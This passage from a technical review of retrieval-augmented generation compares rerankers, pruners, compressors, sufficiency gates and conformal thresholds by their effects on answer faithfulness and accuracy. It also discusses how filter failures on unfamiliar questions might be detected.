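They then compared 122 whole pipelines on 56 questions each. Pipelines with LLMLingua, which prunes individual words, averaged 0.702 for faithfulness, against 0.775 for those without it. Pipelines that graded the retrieved passages and corrected poor retrieval averaged 0.692, about the same as the 0.691 for pipelines with no check. Pipelines that drafted answers and then verified the drafts averaged 0.811, so checking the answer did more for faithfulness than checking the passages. Some checks did harm, as in one multi-hop example where a step meant to improve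 the answer threw out 14 of the 15 retrieved chunks, including supporting evidence.

Retrieval quality and faithfulness were almost uncorrelated across matched pipelines (r = −0.01). A developer who picks a reranker by its nDCG therefore learns little about how faithful the answers will be to the evidence.

Small differences in these scores mean little. When two people scored 50 of the answers, the automatic score differed from the first person's by 0.11 on average. Averaging over many answers cancels some of that error, but a reranker's gain of 0.02 on a few dozen questions could easily be due to chance. The loss from LLMLingua is larger and was measured on many more answers.

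Heavier compression reduces groundedness much more. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025) reports that compression lowered a groundedness score by 30 points on HotpotQA and by around 50 on conversational questions and on summaries of scientific papers. It attributes the drop to "soft" methods, which compress the text into a few vectors. Answers written from LLMLingua's output, which keeps words from the original, were less likely to contain made-up information. ReFilter also passes its evidence to the generator as a single vector, but its tests measured only accuracy.

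The benefit of reranking also seems to vary with the documents being searched. *Optimizing RAG Pipelines for Arabic* (2025) ran the same pipeline with and without a BGE reranker and scored the answers with Ragas. Reranking helped more on loosely structured sources such as books than on a well-structured encyclopedia of Saudi topics, where it made only a marginal difference.

### The biomedical comparison

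*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of choosing ten passages for 250 BioASQ questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer from the same prompt and also judged them. The cross-encoder strategy reranked 30 candidates, the diversity strategy penalised passages that resembled ones already chosen, and query expansion searched with three rewordings of the question.

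| Strategy | Precision of the passages | Faithfulness | Relevance of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 0.809 | 0.897 [0.875, 0.918] | 0.695 |
| BM25 and bi-encoder | 0.817 | 0.893 [0.870, 0.914] | 0.696 |
| Cross-encoder reranking | 0.852 | 0.902 [0.879, 0.922] | 0.701 |
| Query expansion | 0.671 | 0.897 [0.876, 0.917] | 0.680 |
| Diversity | 0.824 | 0.893 [0.871, 0.913] | 0.658 |
| No passages | 0.000 | 0.978 [0.965, 0.990] | 0.287 |

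Cross-encoder reranking scored highest, but the five scores differ by at most 0.009 and their intervals all overlap. The study is large enough that a five-point gain, like Mistral's on the legal questions, would probably have shown up.

The system with no passages got the best faithfulness score. DeepEval, the software that Bal and Puhan used, marks a claim as unfaithful when the passages contradict it, which can't happen if there are no passages. The usual definition requires the passages to support each claim, so a model without passages would score zero for anything it claimed. DeepEval's test is weaker, and a claim that appears nowhere in the ten passages can still pass.

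Bal and Puhan suggest that the prompt, rather than the retrieval strategy, kept the answers grounded. It told the model to use only the retrieved documents, cite each claim, and write "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents fell short. This is plausible, but they never varied the prompt, so their experiment doesn't test it. Query expansion let in many more irrelevant passages than the bi-encoder did, yet faithfulness stayed at 0.897. That result would fit equally well with a score that barely changes when support is missing. The same model wrote and judged the answers, which may have made the judging more lenient.

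Levy and colleagues provide better evidence for the effect of the prompt because they varied it. On the same questions, one pipeline scored 0.613 when the prompt asked for a single concise sentence and 0.774 when it asked the model to support each claim with a passage and say if the context was insufficient. The same change raised the scores of two other pipelines by 0.175 and 0.173. Controlling for answer length reduced the first pipeline's gain from 0.161 to 0.109, which is still larger than any effect they found for a reranker or a pruner.

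Length matters because a longer answer gives the judge more claims to reject. In a separate test that held the passages constant, answers of about 40 tokens scored 0.823 and answers of about 249 tokens scored 0.644. A filter could therefore appear to improve faithfulness just by making the generator write less.

Prompting a model to abstain does not always work either. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 generators to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. On questions with insufficient evidence, the generators still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the time. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and a stronger model may follow the instruction better.

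### What a filter can hide from the score

All these faithfulness scores compare the answer with the text given to the generator. In Bal and Puhan's reranking condition, for instance, the judge received only 10 of the 30 candidate passages, so the score could not reflect a contradiction between a kept passage and a discarded one.

Suppose that random passage 6 in the Eskerby list were instead a council minute from 2002. According to the minute, inspectors found a fault the day before the planned reopening in May 2001, and the public first crossed the new span in March 2002. The minute uses the words "the crossing" for the footbridge, so the reranker scores it only 0.15, and the system still sends passages 4, 1 and 2 to the generator. The generator writes that the flood carried away the central span, that the council replaced it in steel, and that the footbridge reopened in May 2001. Passage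 4 supports all three claims, so the answer's faithfulness is 1.0, but the answer is wrong because the footbridge reopened in March 2002.

Scoring the answer against everything the retriever found may not solve the problem by itself. Passage 4 is still on the full list, and as long as one supporting passage is enough, adding passages can raise the number of supported claims but not lower it, as happened with the £2 million repair cost. To catch the missing minute, the judge also has to look for contradictions.

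| Evidence the judge receives | Test for each claim | Claims that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages 4, 1 and 2 | A passage supports it | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| All ten passages | A passage supports it | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| All ten passages | A passage supports it and none contradicts it | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

DeepEval's search for contradictions made the no-passage score meaningless, but it would be useful here if the judge received the full candidate list. It would also introduce errors. For example, a careless judge might mark down a correct answer because it treats the 1999 notice, which planned a reopening in spring 2000, as contradicting the claim about 2001.

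Scoring answers against only the filtered text can raise the score of a filter that drops contradictions and lower the score of one that drops support for a true claim. A fair test would score the filtered and unfiltered systems against the same full list of retrieved passages and report contradicted claims separately from unsupported ones.

Filters that rewrite passages can hide more errors, because a generator that repeats a sentence the filter invented is scored as fully faithful when its answer is checked against the rewritten text. *EffComp* (2026) measured how often compressed text departs from its source on HotpotQA by asking three language models whether the original passages fully supported it. On average, the models judged that the passages did not fully support 53% of the summaries from RECOMP's abstractive version, 34% of the texts from a compressor called CompAct, and 25% of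 those from EffComp, which selects text instead of writing it.

These figures probably overstate how much the filters invent. The test counted a compressed text as a failure even if the original neither supported nor contradicted it. A filter that only selects text has little chance to invent anything, so some of EffComp's 25% may come from fragments that lost their meaning when cut from the original, or from mistakes by the judges. The 28-point gap between EffComp and RECOMP is better evidence that rewriting adds its own risk.

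### Relevant passages that do not add up to an answer

A reranker scores passages for relevance, but whether the evidence is sufficient to answer a question depends on the whole set. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) compared how closely different retrieval metrics track exact match on multi-hop questions. Ordinary recall, which gives partial credit for finding some of the evidence, had a correlation of 0.69 with exact match, while a stricter metric that gives credit only when every required passage is present reached 0.76. If a question needs two facts, a filter that keeps a highly relevant passage containing one and drops the passage containing the other may have kept nothing useful.

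Joren and colleagues made the first broad study of how models answer with and without sufficient context. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B on FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions, and on the multi-hop sets HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Even with sufficient context, the models usually gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained, and better retrieval alone could not have fixed those errors.

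With insufficient context, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Some answers came from what the model had learned in training, and others combined that with one step of the reasoning from a passage. Yes-or-no questions can also be answered correctly by guessing. The passages are not enough to establish these accurate answers, so a filter that removed insufficient passages would lower accuracy.

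The models also abstained less often when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%.

Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the generator's own confidence, and let the system abstain when the predicted risk was too high rather than whenever the context was insufficient. Among the questions it still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%, with the largest gain for Gemma 2 on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% right overall, using the sufficiency label was no better than using confidence alone. All four models are now several generations old.

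### A gate in front of the generator

The 12-generator study puts the decision in a separate model that runs before any answer exists. Chen and colleagues call it RINSE, and it adds up three scores:

1. One score checks whether every part of the question has a match somewhere in the passages. It splits the question into overlapping windows of four tokens and looks for the best match for each.
2. A reader with 125 million parameters checks whether any passage contains text that it would prefer as an answer over "no answer".
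3. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question with the five best passages, and the system measures how closely its internal state resembles the states that sufficient passages produce.

The evaluation measured how often a scorer ranks a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient set built from the same example, where chance is 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, compared with 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna using the prompt from Joren and colleagues and 0.746 for the best earlier local method. RINSE took 36.5 milliseconds for a typical question.

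One of the datasets, NeoQA, consists of invented news, so no generator could have learned the answers in training. Four methods that judge sufficiency from a generated answer, for example by the generator's confidence in it, scored between 0.503 and 0.520 on NeoQA, barely above chance, while RINSE scored 0.773. Information Gain Pruning also relies on the generator's certainty, so it may have the same weakness.

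When used as a gate, RINSE blocks the generator if the score falls below a threshold. On 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without, the gate reduced the average share of questions that the 12 generators answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. It also saved 13.3% of the generation time.

The gate stopped about 20% of the answers that had too little evidence and 9% of those that had enough. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often retrieval returns too little evidence. If this happens for a fraction p of questions, then for every 100 questions the gate prevents 12.5p answers without enough evidence and loses 7.8(1 − p) answers that had it.

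| Questions with insufficient evidence, out of 100 | Answers prevented | Well-supported answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 38 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 55 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

In the study by Joren and colleagues, 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions lacked sufficient context, which is close to the last row. The first row is more realistic with a good retriever and easy questions, and there the gate makes sense only if an unsupported answer is at least 5.6 times as harmful as a missing one. That may well be true for questions about drug doses, but it probably isn't for questions about a museum's opening hours.

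Even in the balanced test, the gate only slightly reduced the share of answers based on insufficient evidence, from 42.5% to 39.5%. Chen and colleagues measured whether the generators answered, but not whether the answers were correct. Since models are often right without sufficient context, some of the prevented answers were probably correct, so a gate like this can make a system more faithful but less accurate. Moving the gate's threshold shifts the balance between losing faithfulness and losing accuracy.

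The gate performs worse as irrelevant text is added. When the researchers added the same 20 passages to both sides of each comparison, its average fell from 0.847 to 0.804, and on one dataset it fell from 0.925 to 0.790. Filtering out irrelevant passages might therefore help the gate, but the researchers did not test the combination.

This kind of gate would not have detected that the Eskerby minute was missing, because passages 4, 1 and 2 contain a plausible answer and so count as sufficient.

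### Errors from distractors and errors from memory

A generator can go beyond its evidence for two reasons. The first is that a distractor misleads it. If it writes that the footbridge reopened in spring 2000, it has reported the council's plan as an event, and no passage supports the claim. A filter that drops the council's notice removes the cause. The legal study's citations probably improved for this reason. For one question about disclosure of evidence in a fair trial, eight of the ten retrieved passages were about media freedom, and the generator explained the wrong doctrine until the reranker replaced them.

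In the second case, the generator has the right passage but answers from memory anyway. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, point out that nobody can detect this while memory and the passage agree. Post-rationalised citations are hard to detect for the same reason. If the year in passage 4 is changed to 2007, a generator that uses the passage answers "2007", while one that relies on memory still answers "2001". Adjusting the filter can't help, because the evidence is already in the prompt.

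Ju and colleagues built 99,094 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA by replacing, in each passage, the name, place or date that answers the question with another of the same type. The swaps can be clumsy. In one passage, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and a model that answers "Chicago" has arguably detected an error in its source.

Remedies for this kind of unfaithfulness change the generator. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that answers that copied more wording from the passages contained fewer unsupported statements, and trained a model to prefer such answers. Its analysis suggests the training mostly reduced the model's reliance on its memory.

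Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, leave the model's parameters alone and adjust its choice of each token as it writes. The model computes three sets of probabilities for the next token: one from the user's full prompt, one from a prompt that insists on the passages, and one with no passages at all. The system combines them as

p_final ∝ p_user · (p_context / p_memory)^λ

A positive λ pushes the answer towards the passages, and a negative one pushes it towards the model's memory. For example, if the three prompts for the altered Eskerby passage give "2007" probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, with the rest on "2001", then λ = 0.5 raises the probability of "2007" from 0.4 to 0.80, and λ = −0.5 lowers it to 0.10.

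Whether filtering helps or hurts depends mainly on whether the user asked for an answer strictly from the documents or for the truth even if the documents are wrong. On questions whose passages contain planted errors, Jin and colleagues report gains of up to 65.4 points in recovering the true answer. The system gets these answers right by contradicting the passages, so they would be scored as failures on faithfulness.

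## Whether filters fail unnoticed on unfamiliar questions

Developers test a filter on the questions they have, but users later ask different ones. People in Eskerby might start asking about planning law, or about a flood that happened after the filter's training ended. Critics argue that the filter will then drop evidence it should keep, and that nobody will notice.

This argument depends on two claims. The first is that filters get worse on out-of-distribution questions, which differ from the training questions in subject, style, date or the source of the candidate passages. The second is that they fail silently, removing needed evidence without any sign in the system's output or scores. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a filter could also get worse in ways that are easy to see.

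### Questions about recent events

*How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* compares 22 reranking methods on familiar and new questions. The new set has 148 questions about events from April 2025 onward, which most of the models could not have seen in training. A search engine supplied candidate documents, and one researcher graded each as irrelevant, partly relevant or highly relevant. The paper reports that scores on the new questions were 5% to 15% lower than on standard benchmarks, with average drops of 8% for listwise methods, 12% for pointwise methods and 15% for pairwise methods.

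The new questions may just be harder. BM25 gives a rough check, because it only matches words and has no training data that could go out of date. Its nDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 46.4 on the new questions. *REARANK* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 50.6 for BM25 on web-search questions from 2019 and 48.0 on those from 2020. BM25 also scored 3% to 8% lower on the new questions, so part of the rerankers' loss probably comes from the questions being harder rather than unfamiliar.

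The averages are also hard to reproduce from the paper's own scores. EcoRank is the only pairwise method with results on the new questions, and its larger version fell from 59.6 on the 2019 questions to 55.0, a drop of 8% rather than the reported 15%. The listwise reranker ListT5-3B fell from 71.8 to 9.7, which is hard to reconcile with an average listwise loss of 8%.

A score of 9.7 is far below BM25's and close to what a random shuffle of the candidates would get, which suggests a software fault more than a problem with recent events. InRanker, a pointwise reranker that also fell below BM25 on the new questions, shows a similar sign of a fault on the much older Natural Questions. Its three versions differ greatly in size, yet all put a passage with the answer first for exactly 15.90% of the questions, while BM25 did so for 23.46%. Whatever the cause, both rerankers still returned complete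 lists in the usual format, so only someone with relevance labels could have seen that the order was bad.

### Questions of a different kind

A reranker's gain over BM25 is a fairer measure than its raw score because it partly accounts for differences in difficulty. The table shows this gain for RankZephyr, the listwise model trained on GPT-4's rankings. The row on recent events comes from *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* and the other rows come from Zhang and colleagues. In every case, RankZephyr reordered the top BM25 results.

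| Questions | BM25 | RankZephyr | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches from 2019 | 50.6 | 73.9 | +23.3 |
| Events from April 2025 onward | 46.4 | 62.7 | +16.2 |
| Seven other collections, such as Covid research and news | 43.3 | 54.2 | +10.9 |
| BRIGHT, questions that need reasoning | 13.7 | 13.0 | −0.7 |

RankZephyr improves ranking most on the web searches, which are closest to its training data. It lost less of that gain when questions were about recent events than when the type of question changed. On BRIGHT, a system would have ranked slightly better without the reranker.

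BRIGHT covers twelve subjects, including biology, economics and coding. In one example, someone asks why insects' attraction to LED lamps, which give off little heat, is evidence against the idea that insects seek warmth. A helpful document may share few words with such a question. Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasonIR* that BRIGHT questions average 194 tokens, compared with 21 in MS MARCO.

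The training method also affects how well a reranker copes. Zhang and colleagues trained a listwise reranker with reinforcement learning on only 179 annotated questions. They drew many random sets of 20 candidates for each question, which gave about 12,000 usable examples. The main part of the reward was the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

(new nDCG − starting nDCG) / (best possible nDCG − starting nDCG)

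A list that starts at 0.43 and could reach 1.0 has 0.57 to gain, so a reordering that scores 0.80 earns 0.37/0.57, or 0.65. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 17.7 on BRIGHT, up from 15.0 before training. When the researchers instead used supervised fine-tuning on the best orderings, the model scored 14.7, slightly worse than with no training. Lee and colleagues saw the same contrast between the two methods when they trained generators on noisy prompts.

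Zhang and colleagues also found that six of the eight rerankers they tested scored below BM25 on Signal, a collection that contains informal text.

### Candidates from a different retriever

A filter can also receive unfamiliar text when the developer changes the retriever, even if users' questions stay the same. Shao and colleagues built ReasonIR-8B, a bi-encoder for questions that need reasoning, and tested it with an existing reranker, Rank1-7B, which writes out its reasoning before judging each passage. The table shows nDCG@10 on BRIGHT after Rank1 reordered the top 100 candidates from three retrievers. The last column shows the score a perfect reranker would reach with the same candidates.

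| Source of the candidates | Retriever alone | With Rank1-7B | With a perfect reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.5 | 27.5 | 61.6 |
| GritLM-7B | 23.4 | 24.2 | 61.5 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 29.9 | 26.1 | 71.8 |

ReasonIR found the best candidates, yet Rank1 did worse with them than with BM25's candidates, and worse than ReasonIR alone. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because Rank1 learned to reject wrong passages that came mostly from BM25 and one other retriever, while ReasonIR returns different ones. On average, only 28% of the top 100 passages from BM25 and ReasonIR were the same.

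They offer this as a hypothesis, and their data fit other explanations too. The retrievers searched with a longer version of each question, written by GPT-4, while the reranker read only the original, so Rank1 had less information than ReasonIR. A better retriever's mistakes may also be harder to spot because they look more like answers.

A reranker with no ranking training did benefit from better retrieval. Shao and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5 32B to grade each passage from 0 to 5 and used BM25 scores to break ties. The model scored 34.9 with BM25's candidates, 35.8 with GritLM's and 36.8 with ReasonIR's. This fits their explanation, since the model had not learned from any one retriever's mistakes. But Qwen2.5 32B is also more than four times the size of Rank1, which may explain some of the difference.

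All of these scores measure the quality of the ranking, not of the answers. Even so, a developer who installs a better retriever should retest the old reranker, because it may now make the results worse.

### Where filters held up

Changes in wording seem to damage filters less than changes in the type of question or the retriever. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) took thousands of questions from four datasets and had GPT-4o mini make them less formal, less readable or more polite. They also added typos, and translated questions into Afrikaans and back. For example, a plain question about who wrote *Dolores Claiborne* became a chatty one ending in "I'm kinda curious!"

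Rewording questions reduced the relevant material in the retrievers' top five results by about 15% on average. Much of the missing material was still further down the list. For questions with typos, the loss with the retriever Contriever was 22% in the top five but 12% in the top 100. Reranking with a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO brought those passages back up. It improved retrieval by 16.56% for reworded questions and 7.40% for the originals, and answers by 8.50% and 1.83%, respectively.

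The reworded questions' lower starting score can't fully explain their larger percentage gain. To account for all of it, they would have had to start at less than 45% of the originals' retrieval score, and they started at about 85%. They still scored below the originals after reranking. The test changed the questions' style but not their subject, and MS MARCO consists of real web searches, so informal wording may not have been very unfamiliar to the reranker.

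Provence lost almost nothing on biomedical questions without any biomedical training, and InstructRAG beat its competitors on types of question it had not trained on. Chen and colleagues report that ReFilter, the gate inside the generator, beat every other method in 10 of 12 comparisons on familiar question sets and in all 12 on unfamiliar ones. These comparisons show that ReFilter holds up better than its rivals, but it may still have lost accuracy on the unfamiliar questions.

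The evidence doesn't support the critics' full claim, because not all filters get worse on new material. But some perform worse there than the retriever they are supposed to improve, and a good benchmark score doesn't predict which ones will.

### When a failure is visible

Whether users notice a lost passage depends largely on how the generator responds. If it abstains, they can see that something went wrong. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model was instructed to use only the passages provided and to reply "Not enough information" when they did not contain the answer. Each condition had 147 runs covering 37 different questions.

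| What the model received | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from the retriever | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages, and an instruction to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Three true passages on other subjects | 0.0% | 100.0% |

When given the irrelevant passages, the model abstained every time, even though it could answer most of the questions from memory. A filter that failed this way would be easy to notice.

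However, the text a filter keeps is rarely unrelated to the question. It keeps whatever scores highest, so if it dropped passage 4 from the Eskerby list, the generator would probably receive the council notice and the local history rather than the soup recipe. Fasolino also tested misleading text on the right subject by editing false statements into the retrieved passages. With two altered passages, 23.5% of the answers repeated a false detail. More than half of all the answers that repeated one also declined to commit, so a refusal does not prove that the model rejected the bad text.

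Other generators abstain much less often. In the RINSE gate study, generators usually answered without enough evidence, although their prompt told them to abstain. The insufficient passages came from the same examples as the sufficient ones, so they were probably closer to the subject than Fasolino's.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) shows how a small change to a filter can make its failures harder to see. It compared full passages with a pruned version that kept only the three best sentences. The table covers questions that the documents could answer.

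| Text the model received | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Three best sentences | 44% | 13% | 43% |
| Three best sentences and their neighbors | 45% | 25% | 30% |

Pruning cut the time per answer from 25.1 seconds to 8.6 but lowered accuracy by 31 points, nearly all of it through abstentions. Adding the neighboring sentences reduced abstentions by 13 points, but wrong answers rose by 12 points and correct ones by only about 1. The change mostly replaced abstentions with wrong answers, which users are less likely to notice.

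### Counting the failures that stay hidden

A rough calculation shows how many unsupported answers a filter could cause. Suppose the retriever finds the gold passage for 900 of 1,000 questions, and the filter keeps it for 97% of familiar questions but only 80% of unfamiliar ones. Both filter rates are illustrative, not measured. Suppose also that the generator behaves like the average model in the RINSE study, which answered 63.6% of questions with insufficient evidence and 86.1% with sufficient evidence.

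| Out of 1,000 questions | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage reaches the generator | 873 | 720 |
| Filter removes the gold passage | 27 | 180 |
| Unsupported answers caused by the filter | 17 | 114 |
| Abstentions caused by the filter | 10 | 66 |
| All abstentions | 168 | 202 |

Unsupported answers caused by the filter rise from about 17 to about 114, but the abstention rate rises from 16.8% to 20.2%. An operator who watched only the abstention rate could easily mistake that increase for normal variation. The increase is small because the model also abstains on some questions when the evidence is in the prompt, and fewer questions have their evidence in the prompt when the filter fails more often.

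The number of unsupported answers depends heavily on the generator. When questions lacked enough evidence, the most cautious model in the RINSE study still answered 40.0% of them, and the least cautious answered 99.3%. At these rates, the filter would cause between 72 and 179 unsupported answers on the unfamiliar questions. A model that always abstained, as Fasolino's did when given unrelated text, would produce none.

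Some of the 114 answers would still be right, since a strong model can often answer well-known questions from memory. It could do this much less often for questions about a company's private files. Faithfulness scores might not reveal the problem either, since a wrong answer can be supported by a hard distractor that the filter kept.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

One proposed safeguard is to choose the filter's threshold so that it keeps a known share of the correct passages. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into decisions with a known error rate. The procedure has four steps:

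1. The developer collects questions whose source documents are known, and the retriever scores ten passages for each question.
2. A passage counts as correct if it comes from the right document. For Natural Questions, its wording must also overlap enough with the reference answer.
3. The developer picks a tolerable error rate α, such as 0.1, and sorts the scores of the n correct passages from highest to lowest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
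4. For each new question, the system keeps every passage that scores at or above the threshold.

With 19 correct passages and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th-highest score. A new correct passage can score above all 19, between two of them, or below all 19, which gives 20 possible places. If all 20 are equally likely, the new passage scores above the threshold in 18 cases out of 20, or 90% of the time.

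The guarantee depends on all the places being equally likely, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. This assumption fails when new questions differ from the ones used to set the threshold. If correct passages about tax law tend to get lower scores than correct passages about history, a threshold set on history questions might drop half of the correct tax law passages. The system would give no warning, because the threshold and the 90% figure in its documentation would stay the same.

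The guarantee also covers only how often the filter keeps a correct passage. At one point the paper describes it as the chance that a kept passage is correct, which the procedure does not control. A filter that kept everything would never drop a correct passage, but it would also remove no distractors.

Geissler and colleagues tested the filter on 13 question sets with BM25 as the retriever and α = 0.1. Llama 3 8B wrote the answers and GPT-3.5 judged their consistency. The filter helped on nine sets, made almost no difference on Natural Questions and clearly hurt results on three. The table shows seven of the sets.

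| Question set | Questions with at least one passage kept | Consistency without the filter | Consistency with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (needs several facts) | 97.9% | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 94.9% | 68.8 | 74.1 |
| ExpertQA | 93.7% | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Natural Questions | 91.1% | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| eManual | 82.7% | 78.4 | 69.2 |
| FinQA (finance) | 75.8% | 59.7 | 49.5 |
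| TAT-QA (finance) | 61.4% | 65.3 | 49.7 |

Consistency rose by more than 6 points on ExpertQA but fell by about 10 on FinQA and 16 on TAT-QA. The losses came even though the researchers set each threshold with questions from the same dataset. They attribute the losses to the retriever, BM25, which often failed to include the right passage among its ten results for the financial questions. The guarantee doesn't cover passages that the filter never receives, and the scores of the few correct passages BM25 found poorly predicted the scores of the others.

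On TAT-QA, the filter kept at least one passage for 61.4% of questions, and the average share of passages kept was also 61.4%, so the filter must have kept either all ten passages or none for each question. Filtering changed nothing for the questions that kept all ten, so the whole loss of about 16 points came from the other 38.6%, for which the generator received no passages.

### Checks that could expose a failure

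A developer can measure gold recall after filtering by labeling the gold passage for a sample of new questions and counting how often the filter keeps it. This is the most direct check, and a small sample is enough to catch a large drop. With 50 labeled questions, a recall of 80% has a standard error of about 6 points, so it would be clearly distinguishable from 97%. Detecting a drop from 97% to 94% would take about 250 questions. Ghaffari and colleagues used this measure in their experiments with long prompts.

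Checking only whether the answer's words are still in the text can miss serious damage. In the pruning test in *Signed but Steerable*, 96% of the pruned prompts still contained the answer, yet accuracy fell from 75% to 44%.

**Counting what the filter keeps.** An operator can track the share of questions for which at least one passage passes the threshold, which requires no labels. In the conformal tests this share should have been about 90%, and it fell below 85% only on the three sets where the filter did clear harm. Geissler and colleagues tested the measure only as a way to judge whether a retriever suits a question set, not as an alarm on live traffic. The share also became misleadingly high when they added a cross-encoder, because the reranker pushed the wrong passages out of the top ten and nearly everything left passed the threshold. The measure may therefore work poorly for cross-encoders,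 the most common type of filter.

To monitor the filter, the system can answer a small random share of questions twice, once with the filter and once with everything the retriever found, and send the disagreements to a person for review. Researchers routinely compare filtered and unfiltered answers this way, but on questions with known answers. None of the studies here tested it as a monitor on live questions, where nobody knows the right answer.

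Such a monitor would need to allow for random variation. When Fasolino sent each prompt twice with the randomness setting close to its minimum, the two answers matched word for word only 88.4% of the time, although the two runs had almost the same number of correct answers. An operator should therefore compare the meaning of the answers, and run some questions twice without the filter to measure how often the answers differ by chance.

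The system can fall back to the retriever's full list when the filter seems to have failed. The simplest rule is to do this whenever the filter returns no passages. On TAT-QA, that rule would have given every question the same passages as a system with no filter, which should have removed the loss. Geissler and colleagues did not test this fallback.

An abstention could also trigger a second attempt with all the passages. In the calculation for unfamiliar questions, this would happen for 202 of the 1,000 questions. It could recover up to 66 questions for which the filter had removed the evidence, but it would not help with the 114 that the generator had already answered without support.

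Catching those requires a detector that flags missing evidence before or after the model answers, and detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar questions. *Signed but Steerable* measured how well three scores separate answerable from unanswerable questions. It used the AUROC, which is the chance that a random answerable question scores higher than a random unanswerable one, where 0.5 is guessing.

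| Score | SQuAD | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder's relevance score | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Cross-encoder's relevance score | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Question-answering model's margin over "no answer" | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The question-answering model was trained on SQuAD and the cross-encoder on MS MARCO, and each did best on its own training set. Choosing a detector by its results on one set would have meant using the worst one for the other.

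Geissler and colleagues found a similar weakness in a detector that uses the generator's attention. For each retrieved passage, they measured how much attention the model gave it while writing, relative to all the passages and the answer so far. A small classifier predicted from these ratios whether the answer was consistent. Its AUROC reached 0.77 on question sets like those it had trained on and was lower on others. A version that also counted attention to the question and instructions scored up to 0.82, but they warn against using it because it may learn to give low scores to answers on whole subjects, such as finance, regardless of the evidence.
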